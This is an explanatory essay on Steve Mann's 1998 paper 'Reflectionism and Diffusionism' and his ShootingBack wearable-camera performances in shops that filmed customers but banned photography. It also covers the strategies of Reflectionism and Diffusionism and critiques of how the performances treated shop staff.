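# Steve Mann's "Reflectionism and Diffusionism" and the ShootingBack performances

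## Shop cameras, Mann's wearable camera and the ideas he drew on

The engineer and artist Steve Mann published *"Reflectionism" and "Diffusionism"* (1998) in *Leonardo*, a journal for work that combines art, science and technology. The paper is about video surveillance, especially in shops that film their customers but forbid them to take pictures. In the mid-1990s Mann went into such shops wearing a camera, filmed the staff, and made a documentary of the encounters called *ShootingBack*. In the paper he proposes two strategies. Reflectionism uses an institution's own methods on its representatives, while diffusionism spreads wearable cameras so widely that officials can never be sure nobody is filming them. The work is one origin of the idea of sousveillance, in which people record the organisations and officials that watch them.

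Mann was then a doctoral student at the Media Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with degrees in physics and electrical engineering from McMaster University in Ontario. According to the biographical note in his *Artist Statement*, he co-founded MIT's wearable computing project and accepted a post in electrical engineering at the University of Toronto before graduating. He is now a full professor there, according to the university's page on him. His doctoral thesis, *Personal Imaging* (1997), covers topics from the mathematics of combining photographs to instructions for building a wearable computer. Its ninth chapter covers the same ground as the *Leonardo* paper, often in the same sentences. *Leonardo* received the manuscript in February 1997 and Mann submitted the thesis that August, so the two can reasonably be read as versions of one text, though the thesis is often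 clearer where they differ.

### Cameras in banks, shops and streets

According to Mann, the apparent "success" of cameras in banks led department stores to put them at the cash register and then all over the sales floor, and their apparent "success" there led governments to film whole city centres. He calls the result the "surveillance superhighway", meaning networks of video cameras linked to computers and central databases, run by businesses and governments together. He gives no figures for this sequence, but Nieto (1997) reported in *Public Video Surveillance* that police in the United States and many other countries had come to rely more and more on closed-circuit television over the previous decade.

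Baltimore was his example of the last step, though the details are less certain. The thesis says the government "is installing" about 200 cameras downtown as an experiment; the *Leonardo* paper, citing a newspaper article of January 1996, says it has installed them. Other accounts give much lower numbers. Government Technology's *Big Brother's Eyes* reports 16 cameras, at a cost of less than $60,000. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2006), a student newspaper, reports 80 in the network that began in September 1995. On 29 December 1995 a local television programme, *Inside Maryland, Episode 133* (1995), was still covering camera surveillance in the city as a proposal, with comments from the mayor and the American Civil Liberties Union, among others. Two hundred was probably a planned number that the *Leonardo* paper reported as already installed.

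The Baltimore cameras were also less intrusive than Mann's account suggests. They were fixed in place and in plain view, and Government Technology reports that the operators kept the tapes for 96 hours without looking at them, then reused them unless someone had reported a crime. The Christian Science Monitor's *Baltimore's BID for Safe Streets Leads the Way* (1997) describes police or business-district staff monitoring activity, so the practice may have varied. Mann blamed "the government", but a business group, the Downtown Partnership, paid for much of the scheme and spoke for it. This makes Baltimore a better example than he noticed of the alliance of commerce and state that he was warning about. The group's director of public safety, a retired police officer, said the aim was less to fight crime than to make people feel safer.

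It is hard to tell from these reports whether the cameras cut crime. Government Technology reported that crime fell 34 per cent in the area after three years, and The Christian Science Monitor reported a fall of 50 per cent in some areas, but neither gave figures for a comparison district. An ACLU lawyer told the Monitor that the cameras might push crime to unwatched places, and noted that Miami Beach and Newark had dropped video surveillance because it cost too much.

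Mann also gave more intimate examples. Citing a *Newsweek* article of July 1995, he writes that the Sheraton hotel company had hidden cameras in its employees' locker rooms. In the thesis he adds that the company's excuse, as he understood it, was that the cameras protected employees by keeping them from using drugs. The paper also lists a face-recognition system for welfare offices in Massachusetts, a television set-top box that would identify who in the family was watching, and a scanner that could see through clothing. Other examples on the list were being developed at the Media Lab, where Mann was studying. They included an office chair that sensed how its occupant was sitting and a children's bedroom with a microphone and hidden video cameras.

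As Mann sees it, the people in charge in all these cases make a promise about how they will use the pictures. His objection, which he calls "acquisitional privacy", is that an organisation's right to capture someone's image at all can be challenged, whatever it promises to do with the image afterwards.

### Totalitarian surveillance

The performances grew out of Mann's second objection, which concerned shops. In the thesis he defines totalitarian video surveillance as an organisation filming people while prohibiting them from filming. The standard case is a department store that has cameras throughout but bans photography. The store demands that customers account for themselves on video but refuses to do the same.

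Mann called shops "totalitarian", a strong word for a place customers can leave, because he argued that privacy was the wrong thing to measure, or at least not the only thing. People often told him that cameras make a city more like a small town, where everybody gives up some privacy in return for safety. He agreed that a small town and a police state fall at the same point on a scale from privacy to safety. But in a small town the sheriff and the residents know what each other are doing, while in a police state the police know what everyone is doing and nobody else knows what the police are doing.

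To show the difference he plots two quantities against each other: how much individuals disclose, and how much governments and other large organisations disclose. Near the origin nobody discloses much, and everyone has privacy. A totalitarian regime sits where individuals disclose a great deal and the organisation very little; a liberal democracy sits roughly opposite. Along the diagonal line

personal disclosure = collective disclosure

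the arrangement is symmetrical, however much or little privacy people have. Moving along the line changes the amount of privacy, while moving away from it changes who holds power over whom. The plot is a picture of an argument, with no data behind it, but it explains why Mann's response to shop cameras was to bring another camera. One more camera reduces privacy a little. It also moves the shop back towards the line.

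In the same chapter, Mann proposes that surveillance of a person should increase with the damage that person could do to others. Police and armed officials would then be under more surveillance than shoppers.

### The Panopticon and détournement

The paper takes its vocabulary from two older ideas. One is the Panopticon, a building that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century for prisons, schools and workplaces. As Mann describes it, the inmates cannot see or interact with one another, but a guard in a central tower can see any of them. The tower conceals the guard, so an inmate cannot tell whether the guard is looking his way or is even there.

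Mann's source for the Panopticon was *Discipline and Punish* (1975), by the French philosopher Michel Foucault. He took from it the idea that a guard does not have to be watching a prisoner, as long as the prisoner is unsure whether one is. The dark plastic domes on shop ceilings in the 1990s created a similar uncertainty, because customers could not see which way a camera was pointing or whether the dome held one. The comparison fits less well in another respect, since shoppers, unlike Bentham's prisoners, can see and talk to each other. Mann answers in the thesis that the size of modern cities and the fear of crime in them have made people stop talking to strangers, so that they are in effect isolated under a common watcher. He offers this as an observation and does not try to prove it.

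The other idea is détournement. The Situationists, a movement of European artists and political radicals active from 1957 to 1972, used this word for moving a familiar object or image from its usual setting to a disturbing new one, so that people question what they had taken for granted. Mann did this with T-shirts he made when software came in shrink-wrapped boxes with a licence agreement restricting what the buyer could do with it. He printed a parody of such an agreement on a shirt, with restrictions on anyone who might photograph the wearer, including by hidden camera in a fitting room after the shirt came off. Putting this familiar legal language on a person's chest raises the question of why a computer program should have more protection than a face. Moving a surveillance camera from the ceiling to a customer's body can have a similar effect.

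The Situationists' influence on the work from the start is less certain. In his acknowledgements, Mann credits Krzysztof Wodiczko, a former director of MIT's Center for Advanced Visual Studies, with pointing out many of the connections, which suggests that at least some of the theory came after the hardware. But in the thesis, Mann says he built the apparatus partly because he wanted to put the video camera in a disturbing new place. Both could be true, since he kept rebuilding the machine for some twenty years.

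### The wearable camera

Mann called his wearable computer WearComp and the camera built on it WearCam. The early history rests on his own account. He dates the first versions to the 1970s, when he was a hobbyist who wanted a "photographer's assistant" to control flash lamps while he lit a scene piece by piece. He considers a 1981 version, carried on a metal backpack frame, the first that was a general-purpose computer. Later versions were smaller. A 1980 display used a picture tube an inch and a half across, heavy enough to need a helmet. By the late 1980s, he writes, smaller tubes allowed a version mounted on eyeglasses. Descriptions published at the time exist from the mid-1990s. *Wearable, tetherless computer-mediated reality* (Mann, 1996) describes WearCam as a wearable system with video processing and a wireless Internet connection.

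The apparatus changed constantly, but the path of a picture through it was roughly this:

1. A camera at or near the eye films what is in front of the wearer.
2. A small screen in the eyewear shows the camera's picture to the wearer, who sees some or all of the world through it.
3. A computer processes the picture. The wearer controls it with a few push-buttons, for example on a belt, while walking about.
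4. A radio transmitter sends the picture to a base station elsewhere.
5. The base station passes it on to the Internet, where other computers store it.

The screen showed Mann what his camera was recording, which a person with a camera strapped to a helmet has to guess. He got the framing right because he was looking through the camera to find his way around, and he remarks in the thesis that if he set it badly he would trip and fall.

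For years the computer in step 3 stayed in a building, because until the early to mid-1990s no machine small enough to wear could process live video. Mann wore the camera, the screen and the controls. A good microwave link carried the video to the computer, and a poorer UHF link brought the processed picture back to his eye. He gave the computer the better link because image-processing software handled interference less well than he did; he could still find his way around in a "snowy" world. The antennas stood on the roof of what he says was the tallest building in the city. He reports good reception on the university campus, moderate reception over much of the city, and some in a nearby city.

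In the version Mann used for *ShootingBack*, the camera and screen sat inside what looked like ordinary dark sunglasses. A wire ran from them down to electronics in a large shirt pocket or sewn into a special undergarment, and he needed long hair to cover it. Staff can see when someone holds up a camcorder and can enforce the shop's rule against filming on the spot, but they have no visible sign that a person in sunglasses looking at the shelves is filming.

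In 1994 Mann began sending the pictures straight to the web, under the name Wearable Wireless Webcam. MIT Media Lab's *A brief history of wearable computing* also gives 1994 as the year he started transmitting images from a head-mounted camera to the web, though the Media Lab was his own institution. Visitors to the site saw a series of still pictures. *"Reflectionism" and "Diffusionism"* reproduces a set from 1995 in which a man at the MIT bookstore tells Mann that he may not take pictures there. By 1998, according to Mann's *Beyond Wearable Computing* (1998), the webcam and its wireless Internet connection fitted into ordinary-looking sunglasses and clothing.

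Sending the pictures away also let distant computers work on them together. Mann had written software that lined up overlapping frames and merged them into one large, sharp image, with a ragged outline that followed where he had looked. One such image in the thesis joins 117 pictures into a very wide view of an interior with dark domes on its ceiling.

### Pictures that a guard could not seize

The radio link also protected the pictures from confiscation, which may have made it the most important part of the design for the shop performances. A guard who catches a customer with an ordinary camera can demand the film or tape, and once he has it the record is gone. If a guard took Mann's glasses, and even the computer, the pictures would already be on machines at various sites around the world.

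Mann took the idea of storing pictures away from the body directly from those who used surveillance cameras. A bank robber cannot destroy the video of the robbery, he points out, because the bank records it somewhere out of the robber's reach. Remote storage gave a customer wearing a camera the same protection. The web strengthened it because strangers could copy the pictures. Mann himself no longer knew how many copies there were, so he could not have handed them all over even under pressure. In the thesis he contrasts this with the common belief that reproduction reduces the value of a work of art. His pictures were valuable partly because nobody could get rid of them, so every copy added to their value.

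Mann's favourite illustration is a shop that has illegally chained its fire exits shut. A customer with a still camera might photograph the chains but have the film seized at the door. Mann could telephone the fire marshal from inside the shop, and the marshal could look at the doors in a web browser on a desktop computer while they talked. Mann also expected the live audience to deter guards from being rough, since his friends and relatives were quite likely to be watching at any given moment. The fire marshal example is hypothetical, and the deterrent effect is a hope about how guards would behave. The protection of the pictures is more certain, because the system sent them by radio to a base station. If the radio link failed, a picture could be seized as easily as anyone else's.

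Mann worried about courts as well as guards. People told him they were uneasy about confiding in someone whose computer might be subpoenaed, and ordinary encryption would not help if somebody could force him to give up the key. So he proposed locking the stored data with the public keys of other people in his online community. A public key lets anyone lock a file that only the key's owner can open. Mann would then need his friends' help to read his own records, and they could refuse if they thought he was asking under duress.

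## How the ShootingBack performances worked

By the time Mann spoke to anyone in a shop, the camera in his sunglasses was already recording. He also carried an ordinary camcorder, which he did not use at first. Mann, in *Shooting Back*, his entry for the Prix Ars Electronica, an Austrian prize for digital art, gives the most detailed account of what came next. An encounter went roughly like this:

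1. Mann approached an employee with the camcorder at his side, pointing away.
2. He asked about the shop's cameras: what the "mysterious ceiling domes" were, for example, or why the shop was taking pictures of him without his permission.
3. The employee told him that he was paranoid and that only criminals were concerned about cameras.
4. Mann raised the camcorder to his eye and pointed it at the employee.
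5. The employee, in many cases, showed great concern about the camcorder.

The performances depend mostly on the employee's remark that only criminals dislike cameras. If he then becomes concerned about a camera himself, either he has something to hide or he was wrong about people who dislike cameras. Mann calls this reaction "self-incriminating".

The accounts differ in their details. In the thesis, Mann pulls the camcorder out of a satchel once he has his answer. In his later book *Cyborg*, he puts the question to the management, according to a passage quoted by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. He probably varied the performance, and each account describes a typical visit rather than a particular one.

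### Two cameras and two audiences

Mann's sunglasses recorded whatever he looked at, so he liked to say that he *was* a camera, and he did not need the camcorder to get pictures. His thesis gives two reasons for carrying it anyway. First, ShootingBack was a "meta-documentary", a documentary about making a documentary, and the hidden camera could show the film-maker's work from his own point of view. Second, he wanted confrontation, and staff could not react to a camera they did not know about. With the sunglasses alone, he would have recorded the remark about criminals and nothing after it, and with the camcorder alone, he would probably have had an argument about the camcorder before anyone made the remark.

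Because of this second purpose, Mann compares the film to the original cinéma vérité of the French anthropologist Jean Rouch and the sociologist Edgar Morin, who involved themselves in what they filmed. He contrasts it with the "direct cinema" of Robert Drew and Richard Leacock, who kept their involvement low. The comparison is fair with regard to provocation, but the people in Rouch and Morin's best-known film, *Chronicle of a Summer*, knew about the camera and later discussed the footage on screen, while Mann's subjects did not know about the camera that did most of the recording.

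The performances had two audiences. Remote viewers visited Mann's gallery on the web and knew they had come to look at something. The staff and customers in the shop did not realise at first that they were an audience. Mann writes that on one level the staff were the "enemy", since he was shooting at them, but that he also meant to educate them, and he calls teaching "an act of love and human compassion". In the thesis he adds that he regarded them as fellow members of the "oppressed".

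Mann cared more about the audience in the shop. In *WearCam*, a post to an online forum run by Ars Electronica, he describes the website as a traditional gallery and the confrontations as the more important part of the work. He takes a similar view of museums in *Existential Technology*, a later article in *Leonardo*, where he calls the objects in them "little more than the residue left over from a live performance".

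### What the viewer sees

The film is shot from Mann's point of view. First, he talks face to face with an employee. Then the eyecup of a camcorder comes up towards the viewer until it fills the view, and the employee's face reappears inside, on the small viewfinder screen. The viewer then sees the employee through both cameras at once.

The camcorder was also recording, so Mann used a split screen to show its pictures beside the view from the sunglasses. In his thesis he mentions two 1968 films that use split screens, *The Boston Strangler* and *The Thomas Crown Affair*. Unlike those films, his split screen did not crop the pictures to fit, and he thought the effect was closer to a guard's monitors showing four surveillance cameras at once.

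Mann also rotated most of the film by 90 degrees. Television pictures of the time had a width-to-height ratio of 4:3, which wastes space on either side of a face. The rotated picture, at 3:4, fits a face well and brings the viewer closer to the person. This left room on the screen for two smaller windows, one with the camcorder's picture and one with "flashbacks", pictures he had recorded earlier. For full-length shots he used a diagonal layout, with the standing person stretching from corner to corner.

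The illusion was imperfect because in some shots the employee seems to look slightly past the viewer. This happened because Mann had trouble building a completely hidden camera that still let him see into a camcorder's viewfinder. He writes that he fixed this in a later model.

Mann thought that the film succeeded where earlier attempts at a first-person view had failed, such as *Lady in the Lake*, a 1947 Hollywood detective film shot almost entirely through the hero's eyes. He attributes this to having worn the apparatus for so long that he forgot about it. For instance, it gave him little side vision, so when he talked to two people he had to turn his head from one to the other, and the recording followed the conversation without his planning it. This plausibly explains why the footage might look natural, but he does not report what viewers thought of it.

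### Looking for someone responsible

The man at the MIT bookstore who told Mann not to take pictures claimed to represent the shop, but according to Mann's caption to the images, he declined to identify himself and did not appear to be wearing a name tag. Mann explains in the thesis that he believed him because the same man had confronted him there many times. The incident belongs to Wearable Wireless Webcam, Mann's live broadcast to the web, rather than to ShootingBack, but it shows how he worked. He returned to the same shop repeatedly, and by then at least one person there knew who he was and what he was likely to do.

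Mann's software treated each image as a set of light measurements, which a distant viewer could use to choose the direction, framing and exposure of a picture afterwards. This raised the questions of whether the bookstore's ban on photography also forbade customers to take light readings, and who the photographer was if someone on the web then made a picture from them. Mann enjoyed being able to answer that he did not know.

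Mann had learned this kind of answer from the shops. In his later description of ShootingBack, the clerks he questioned about the cameras said the decision was up to management. Management said the directive came from head office, and head office said it was just policy, or that it was for insurance. One director of security told him, "You should go after the manufacturers," and said his own firm bought security products only because they were available. Mann says this exchange is in the film.

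Each of these answers could well be true, since clerks do not set policy and insurers do impose conditions. Together, they mean that a customer who objects to the cameras can find plenty of people who operate, pay for or defend them, but nobody who will admit to having decided on them. Mann built a separate performance, *My Manager*, on the idea that a customer could make the same excuse.

### Dates, showings and an early reading

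Sources date ShootingBack to either 1996 or 1997. Mann cites his unpublished 1996 manuscript about it, so he had probably shot at least part of the film by then, and the August 1997 thesis treats it as finished. Rhee's *Mirroring Medusa* (1999) dates it to 1997. The dates most likely differ because he had filmed it by 1996 and it became more widely known the following year, though neither author explains the date.

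Mann put excerpts on his website, the main place to see them. The Prix Ars Electronica entry has no year, but Mann is still described as a doctoral student in its biographical note, which suggests 1997 or earlier. According to the prize's archive, it documents award-winning projects with catalogue texts. Mann's entry has one, so the film probably received some recognition, although the entry doesn't name an award. Mann also had an exhibition at MIT's List Visual Arts Center from 9 October to 28 December 1997. He gives those dates in his acknowledgements in *Leonardo* but doesn't list the works, so it is unclear whether ShootingBack was among them.

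Rhee, an art historian at Boston University, presented *Mirroring Medusa* at a conference on information visualisation in London. Rhee sees the film as Mann's way of shooting back at "the power of institutions and capital", and thinks the quarrels it provokes let viewers examine how that power is built. Rhee calls this power "capillary", Foucault's term for power that works through small everyday dealings and not only from a ruler down. If power works this way, an argument with a clerk about a ceiling dome is a sensible place to study it, and this would help explain why Mann could not find the person at the top.

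Rhee's description also differs from Mann's on how people reacted. Mann writes that his performances left people tongue-tied and, he believed, in deep thought, while Rhee writes that the filming usually led to quarrels with clerks or guards. Both could be true, since people can quarrel and think about it afterwards, but a viewer can see a quarrel, whereas Mann was guessing that people were deep in thought.

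### How much the reactions prove

Mann chose the shops, asked the questions, ran both cameras and selected the excerpts. In describing the film, he writes about what staff "typically" said and "often" did, but doesn't give the number of shops, visits or refusals. The footage can therefore show that some employees reacted as he says, but not how common that reaction was. The split screen also calls for some caution, because Mann decided which pictures to put next to each other, including older ones in the flashback window. Wearable Wireless Webcam, by contrast, sent out pictures unedited as they came.

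Mann distinguishes between violating people's privacy and violating their solitude. A camera in a ceiling or a pair of sunglasses takes someone's picture without interrupting them, but a stranger who holds a camcorder up to their face also forces an encounter on them. By Mann's own account, the camcorder was therefore the greater intrusion. Even an employee who reacted as he describes, accepting the ceiling cameras but objecting to the camcorder, was not necessarily a hypocrite.

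In other performances, Mann wore older, bulkier versions of his apparatus and told guards that it was a personal safety device for reducing crime. They reacted quite differently than they did to a hand-held camera, and he could take pictures openly in shops that prohibited photography. Mann attributed this to having used the guards' own rhetoric against them, which left them unable to apply their policy. Another possible explanation is that the manner of filming bothered them more than the filming itself.

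Some employees were presumably just enforcing a rule, but the encounter still refutes the remark about criminals. Many people who have committed no crime dislike having a camera pointed at them, as the employee now does.

### The objection about front-line staff

A department store clerk usually had not chosen the cameras and could not take them down. The clerk also had not agreed to appear in a film on the web. The shop's cameras were filming the clerk too, often for a whole shift. Mann knew that employers filmed their staff, since he had complained about the hidden cameras in Sheraton's employee locker rooms. His own measure compares what individuals disclose with what organisations disclose. By that measure, filming a clerk adds to the disclosure of an individual who already discloses a good deal, while the executive who ordered the cameras is not filmed.

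The problem has become more common as camera glasses have become ordinary. Jacobin's *The Customer Is Always Watching* (2026) retells the case, first reported by The Verge, of Toru Hinkle, who was stocking shelves at a Target store when two men asked for the price of an item and kept asking after Hinkle had told them. Hinkle then noticed a light blinking on one man's glasses. The men were filming, and they deliberately misgendered Hinkle and a manager who came to help. The video drew hundreds of thousands of views. The men wanted a reaction and, unlike Mann, had no argument to make about surveillance. But Hinkle was in much the same position as Mann's clerks. An employee has to deal with a customer who asks a question, and by the time the purpose is clear, the employee has already been filmed.

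A 2012 post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog discussed a dispute between Mann and employees of a McDonald's. It described Mann as a concentration of power in his own right, with a wide network and recording equipment years ahead of what consumers could buy. The employees could at most say what they remembered, and the public had not heard their side. Mann had the same advantage over shop staff in the 1990s because he had two cameras and a website.

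In a note to the opening of the thesis's ninth chapter, Mann accepts that the audience of a performance may include people who are not directly responsible for what their organisation does. He writes that the performance "is not meant to be fair and objective" and that its purpose is to raise awareness of something more widespread. He adds that responsibility for surveillance is spread out, with no single identifiable oppressor, and that clerks absolve themselves by blaming someone higher up.

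This is a reasonable defence of asking clerks the question, because they are the first to pass the blame along, but it is a weaker defence of publishing their faces. Mann could have made the point about responsibility with the answers alone, and an awareness campaign that is unfair to the people in it needs some justification for treating them that way.

Mann later gave a more practical reason in *Existential Technology*, where he says that he deliberately approached low-level clerks because this brought him face to face with top officials much faster than writing letters or waiting on hold. A clerk who wants to avoid the camera fetches a manager who was supposedly unavailable. He gives no figures for this either, but it is easy to believe. The method does, however, work by making the clerk uncomfortable. And in ShootingBack, reaching a senior person did not settle much, because the director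 of security blamed someone else.

The surveillance scholar Torin Monahan raised a different objection in a 2006 article that examined ShootingBack alongside other protests against cameras. The philosopher Huub Dijstelbloem, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Counterveillance* (2015), quotes Monahan's conclusion that such activism tends to "individualize surveillance problems and methods of resistance", which leaves the institutions, policies and cultural assumptions behind the cameras relatively safe from attack. On this view, confronting a clerk is misdirected more than unfair, because the shop can keep its cameras even if the clerk loses the argument.

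Dijstelbloem thinks Monahan's conclusion leaves something out. He cites Rozalinda Borcila, an artist whom the authorities deported after she filmed the security at Schiphol airport. He argues that her project raised a political question about the institutions involved, even though she was one person with a camera. Mann could be defended in a similar way, because he put his question to clerks, managers and a director of security, and recorded each of them passing it on.

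## The two strategies of the 1998 paper

When Mann asked clerks why the shop was filming him, he was relying on acquisitional privacy, his objection to the filming itself. In the *Leonardo* paper, he bases this objection on self-ownership. Copyright protects what people make on purpose, and Mann suggests that similar protection could cover what they give off by existing, such as their physical appearance.

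In his thesis, Mann counts fingerprints, telephone conversations and the list of books a person has borrowed from a library as "humanistic property". He thinks such property deserves at least as much protection as software. Someone who copies a program deprives its owner of some profit on a thing that was for sale, but a person's likeness was never for sale, and Mann compares taking it to stealing family heirlooms.

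Mann tried the idea on MIT's card office. He set up a "modelling agency", and students who joined it signed over the rights to their likeness. They could pose for an identity card only if the office signed the agency's contract. The contract required the office to delete the picture from its database after making the card. If the office kept a copy, the agency would own the hardware and software that stored it. According to Mann, the office preferred signing to printing a card without a picture.

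The scheme also shows a difficulty with treating a face as property. The students protected their faces by transferring the rights to a friendly agency, but anyone who can do that can also transfer them to a shop, perhaps by walking past a notice at the door.

### Five defences of surveillance

Mann lists five ways in which people defend the cameras they run or work with. One is secrecy, since dark domes hide the cameras and the security trade seldom debates its methods in public. Rhetoric is the language of the signs, such as "loss prevention" and "For YOUR protection you are being videotaped". Constancy means that the cameras are a fixed part of the building, whereas customers would soon complain if clerks followed them around with camcorders. In the other two, which Mann had already encountered at the counter, staff appeal to a higher authority, such as a manager or an insurer, or treat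 the critic as a suspect.

The list does not include the defence that the cameras work. Mann grants in the thesis that they may reduce theft and so lower prices, but he complains that people use these benefits to avoid discussing the drawbacks. A manager with figures showing that the cameras reduce theft could still use this defence, and Mann does not answer it in any of the performances.

### Reflectionism

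Reflectionism means turning these methods on the people who use them. Mann builds on the Situationists' détournement by making the institution's own representatives its audience. A surveillance camera hanging in a gallery could be détournement, but it becomes Reflectionism when a customer wears it into a shop and points it at the manager. Mann chose the name both for the mirror and for the deep thought, or reflection, that he hoped the mirror would cause.

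A visit to a bagel shop in Mann's thesis shows the method at its simplest. Mann noticed a camera pointing at him from a shelf. The owner told him that it was just a video camera, nothing to worry about, and that he had it in case someone came in with a gun. Mann took a heavy pair of glasses fitted with two cameras out of his backpack and walked over. When the owner asked about them, Mann also said that it was just a video camera, nothing to worry about, and that he had it in case someone attacked him with a gun. He added that he did not know how many sites around the world were receiving the pictures.

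Mann says he exposed the absurdity of an argument by agreeing with it. The antenna sticking out of his hat also made him harder to dismiss as a Luddite. The exchange is a fair test of consistency, because if the risk of an armed attack justifies the owner's camera, it seems to justify Mann's. The owner had two possible replies, though. He could set conditions on his own premises, and his tape presumably stayed in the shop, while Mann was sending pictures to strangers.

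In the thesis he matches each of the five defences with a way of mirroring it:

| Defence | In the shop | Mann's mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Dark domes hide the cameras, or the lack of them | Hidden cameras, and clothing that may or may not hold one |
| Rhetoric | Signs describe the cameras as protection for customers | He calls his camera a personal safety device |
| Constancy | The cameras are part of the building | His camera is part of his clothing |
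| Higher authority | The manager or the insurer requires the cameras | *My Manager*, in which his own manager requires his |
| Criminalising the critic | Staff suggest that only a thief would object | A form on which objectors declare that they are not hiding a crime |

The table probably came after some of the performances. Mann writes in *WearCam* that *My Manager* gave rise to Reflectionism, so he seems to have drawn the theory from at least one of the performances it explains.

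### Maybe Camera, Probably Camera and No Camera

People who saw Mann's webcam were often too fascinated by the equipment to notice the idea behind it, so he looked for versions that needed less equipment. He presents them as recipes, in the tradition of conceptual art, and some are simple enough for readers to repeat.

To make the Maybe Camera, the reader attaches a piece of dark acrylic, three inches by four, to a bulky sweatshirt. Around it is a notice to staff that, "For YOUR protection", a video record of them and their establishment may be going to remote locations. The notice ends with "ALL CRIMINAL ACTS PROSECUTED!" The reader wears the shirt into a shop that films its customers but bans photography. The basic version has no camera, so a guard who objects cannot say that the wearer is breaking the rule. He is objecting to a piece of plastic that might hide a camera, and the shop's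 ceiling domes may also be empty.

Probably Camera replaces the acrylic with a real ceiling dome, mounted on a backpack and facing backwards. The wearer leaves the room while someone else rolls two dice. If the total is two or three, the helper puts a small light bulb in the dome, with enough ballast to match the weight of a camera. For any higher total the helper installs a working camera, which people on the web can steer. Two dice can fall in 36 ways, of which one gives a total of two and two give a total of three. The chances are therefore:

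- no camera: 3/36 = 1/12, or about 8 per cent
- camera: 33/36 = 11/12, or about 92 per cent

If a guard asks what is in the dome, the wearer can truthfully say that he is not certain. Mann suggests adding that it may be a light fixture, since guards at Tower Records, a chain of record shops, had told him that their own domes were light fixtures. The answer is not very candid, because the wearer agreed to odds of eleven in twelve and knows what he is probably doing. To stay uncertain, he also has to avoid looking at the web page that controls the camera.

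No Camera takes two visits. On the first, the performer hides a pinhole camera and a microphone in a baseball cap and asks the staff about their cameras. On the second, he leaves the camera behind and wears a flat television screen on his shirt that shows the earlier recording. If someone tells him that filming is forbidden, he replies that he is only wearing a television, and flips through the channels until he reaches what must be "a VERY local channel". Mann meant the delay to represent how video separates cause from effect. The piece also puts the staff in the position of a customer who worries about the tape, since the recording's existence bothers them even though nobody is filming them any more.

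### My Manager and the deletion form

In *My Manager*, people elsewhere direct Mann through typed radio messages (radio teletype) while he runs an errand in a shop. He might buy a pencil and walk straight past the magazines because his manager does not allow him to stop and browse. If a clerk asks about the cameras he is wearing, he says they are a company uniform. He explains that he trusts the clerk, but that his manager is "really paranoid" and thinks shopkeepers want to accuse her employees of shoplifting.

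Mann uses the term "subservience empowerment" for the freedom a person gains by being under orders, or pretending to be. His model is the used-car salesman who says he must consult his manager, drinks a coffee alone, and returns to say that the manager refused the offer. The customer cannot argue with the absent manager. Mann invented a similar absent superior for the ordinary shopper, who does not have one.

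Mann later made the fiction more official. He reports in *Computer Architectures for Personal Space* that he founded a federally incorporated company, EXISTech, and appointed himself assistant mailroom clerk. In a uniform, he could take pictures in plain sight, even with a flash lamp. He also answers the shops' remark about insurance by describing a life-insurance policy that costs one cent a year if the customer wears a camera and two cents if he does not. The customer picks the cheaper policy and can then blame the insurer for the camera.

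Staff who were unhappy about the pictures received a Request for Deletion form, which Mann reproduces in full in *WearCam*. It required a name, a social security number, a signature and a right thumbprint, which an employee would help to centre. Applicants had to choose a reason, though only organisations with government links could choose "national security", and declare that they were not trying to conceal a crime, such as chaining the fire exits shut. A committee would then decide whether to delete the picture or mark it as noteworthy. According to the form, the company might flag applicants as suspicious simply for applying.

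To get rid of one photograph, a clerk would have had to hand over much more personal information than the photograph contained. This works well as a parody of an institution that treats every objection as a sign of guilt. It also had a practical effect on the clerk, who really had been photographed and had no easy way to have the picture removed.

Mann (1997) warns in *Humanistic Intelligence* that an employer could use the *My Manager* apparatus to control or enslave its wearer. He also describes a variant, *Painful Disconnect*, in which he would rig his clothing to give him an electric shock if he lost his Internet connection. If a guard then asked him to step into a lift, he could honestly answer that it would hurt. He wanted to suggest that cutting people off from outside witnesses against their will should count as a human rights violation.

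### A device that was hard to remove

A shop could still ask Mann to take his camera off, and he wanted it to be as permanent as the surveillance domes on the shop's ceiling. In an early version of *Cyborgian Primitive*, which the thesis dates to the early and mid-1980s, he grew his hair through a fine mesh in a skull cap and let it tangle on the other side. He could then mount equipment on the cap, and he would have had to shave his head to remove it. He also used metallic hair dye, which helped his hair serve as part of the ground plane for a transmitter.

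In a later version, Mann's reason for keeping the apparatus on was his eyesight. He writes that after wearing it for long enough he could not see properly without it, and that removing it caused nausea and dizziness. A guard who wanted it off could sign a form accepting responsibility for any harm, including brain damage. Mann supports the claim that his vision had adapted by citing earlier scientists' experiments with inverting and reversing glasses, but he gives no evidence that removing the apparatus could cause brain damage. The shop could still ask him to leave with the apparatus on.

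### Diffusionism

Mann proposes Diffusionism in case Reflectionism fails to raise enough awareness to meaningfully reduce the misuse of video surveillance. He would spread wearable Maybe Cameras until officials might encounter one anywhere. This reverses the Panopticon, because the guard knows that a prisoner might be watching him, whether or not one is. In *WearComp and WearCam as nomadic personal infowar machines*, Mann (1998) compares this to an armed standoff and calls the result "mutually assured accountability". He thinks a look-alike may work as well as a real camera, since officials only have to think they might be photographed.

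He had already tried this with a group. Several people went shopping with him in wearable apparatus, so the staff had to deal with all of them at once. They re-enacted the outing for a photograph dated 1995 in the paper. In the caption, Mann asks readers whether they can tell which units are working. The thesis gives part of the answer. He had built four of the units himself, three of those could connect to the Internet, and two were running.

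In *Firing Squad*, even the wearers did not know whether their units held a real camera. Mann describes making eleven units with dark plastic fronts, of which one or two held a real camera and transmitter and the rest held dummy lenses and circuit boards. He sealed them all in black epoxy and gave each a battery connector.

Suppose that eleven people wear these units into a shop and only one unit works. A clerk who serves one wearer, picked at random, has a 1 in 11 chance of facing the camera, or about 9 per cent. If he serves three of them, the chance is 3 in 11, or about 27 per cent. With two working units, the chance that at least one of the three customers has one is

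1 − (9/11 × 8/10 × 7/9) = 27/55, or about 49 per cent.

The clerk cannot tell which customer has the camera, so if he is worried about it he has to be careful with all eleven. One camera can therefore affect behaviour as much as many would, just as one working camera dome can on a ceiling of empty ones. The effect would probably wear off if the pictures never had any consequences. Look-alikes work as well as real cameras only while enough people carry real ones and sometimes use what they record.

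The units also spread the blame. Mann says none of the wearers was guilty of knowingly taking pictures, because none of them knew who had the working camera. But the group knew it was bringing one in. Mann had complained that nobody in a department store would take responsibility for the cameras, yet his own design left nobody in the group able to take responsibility either.

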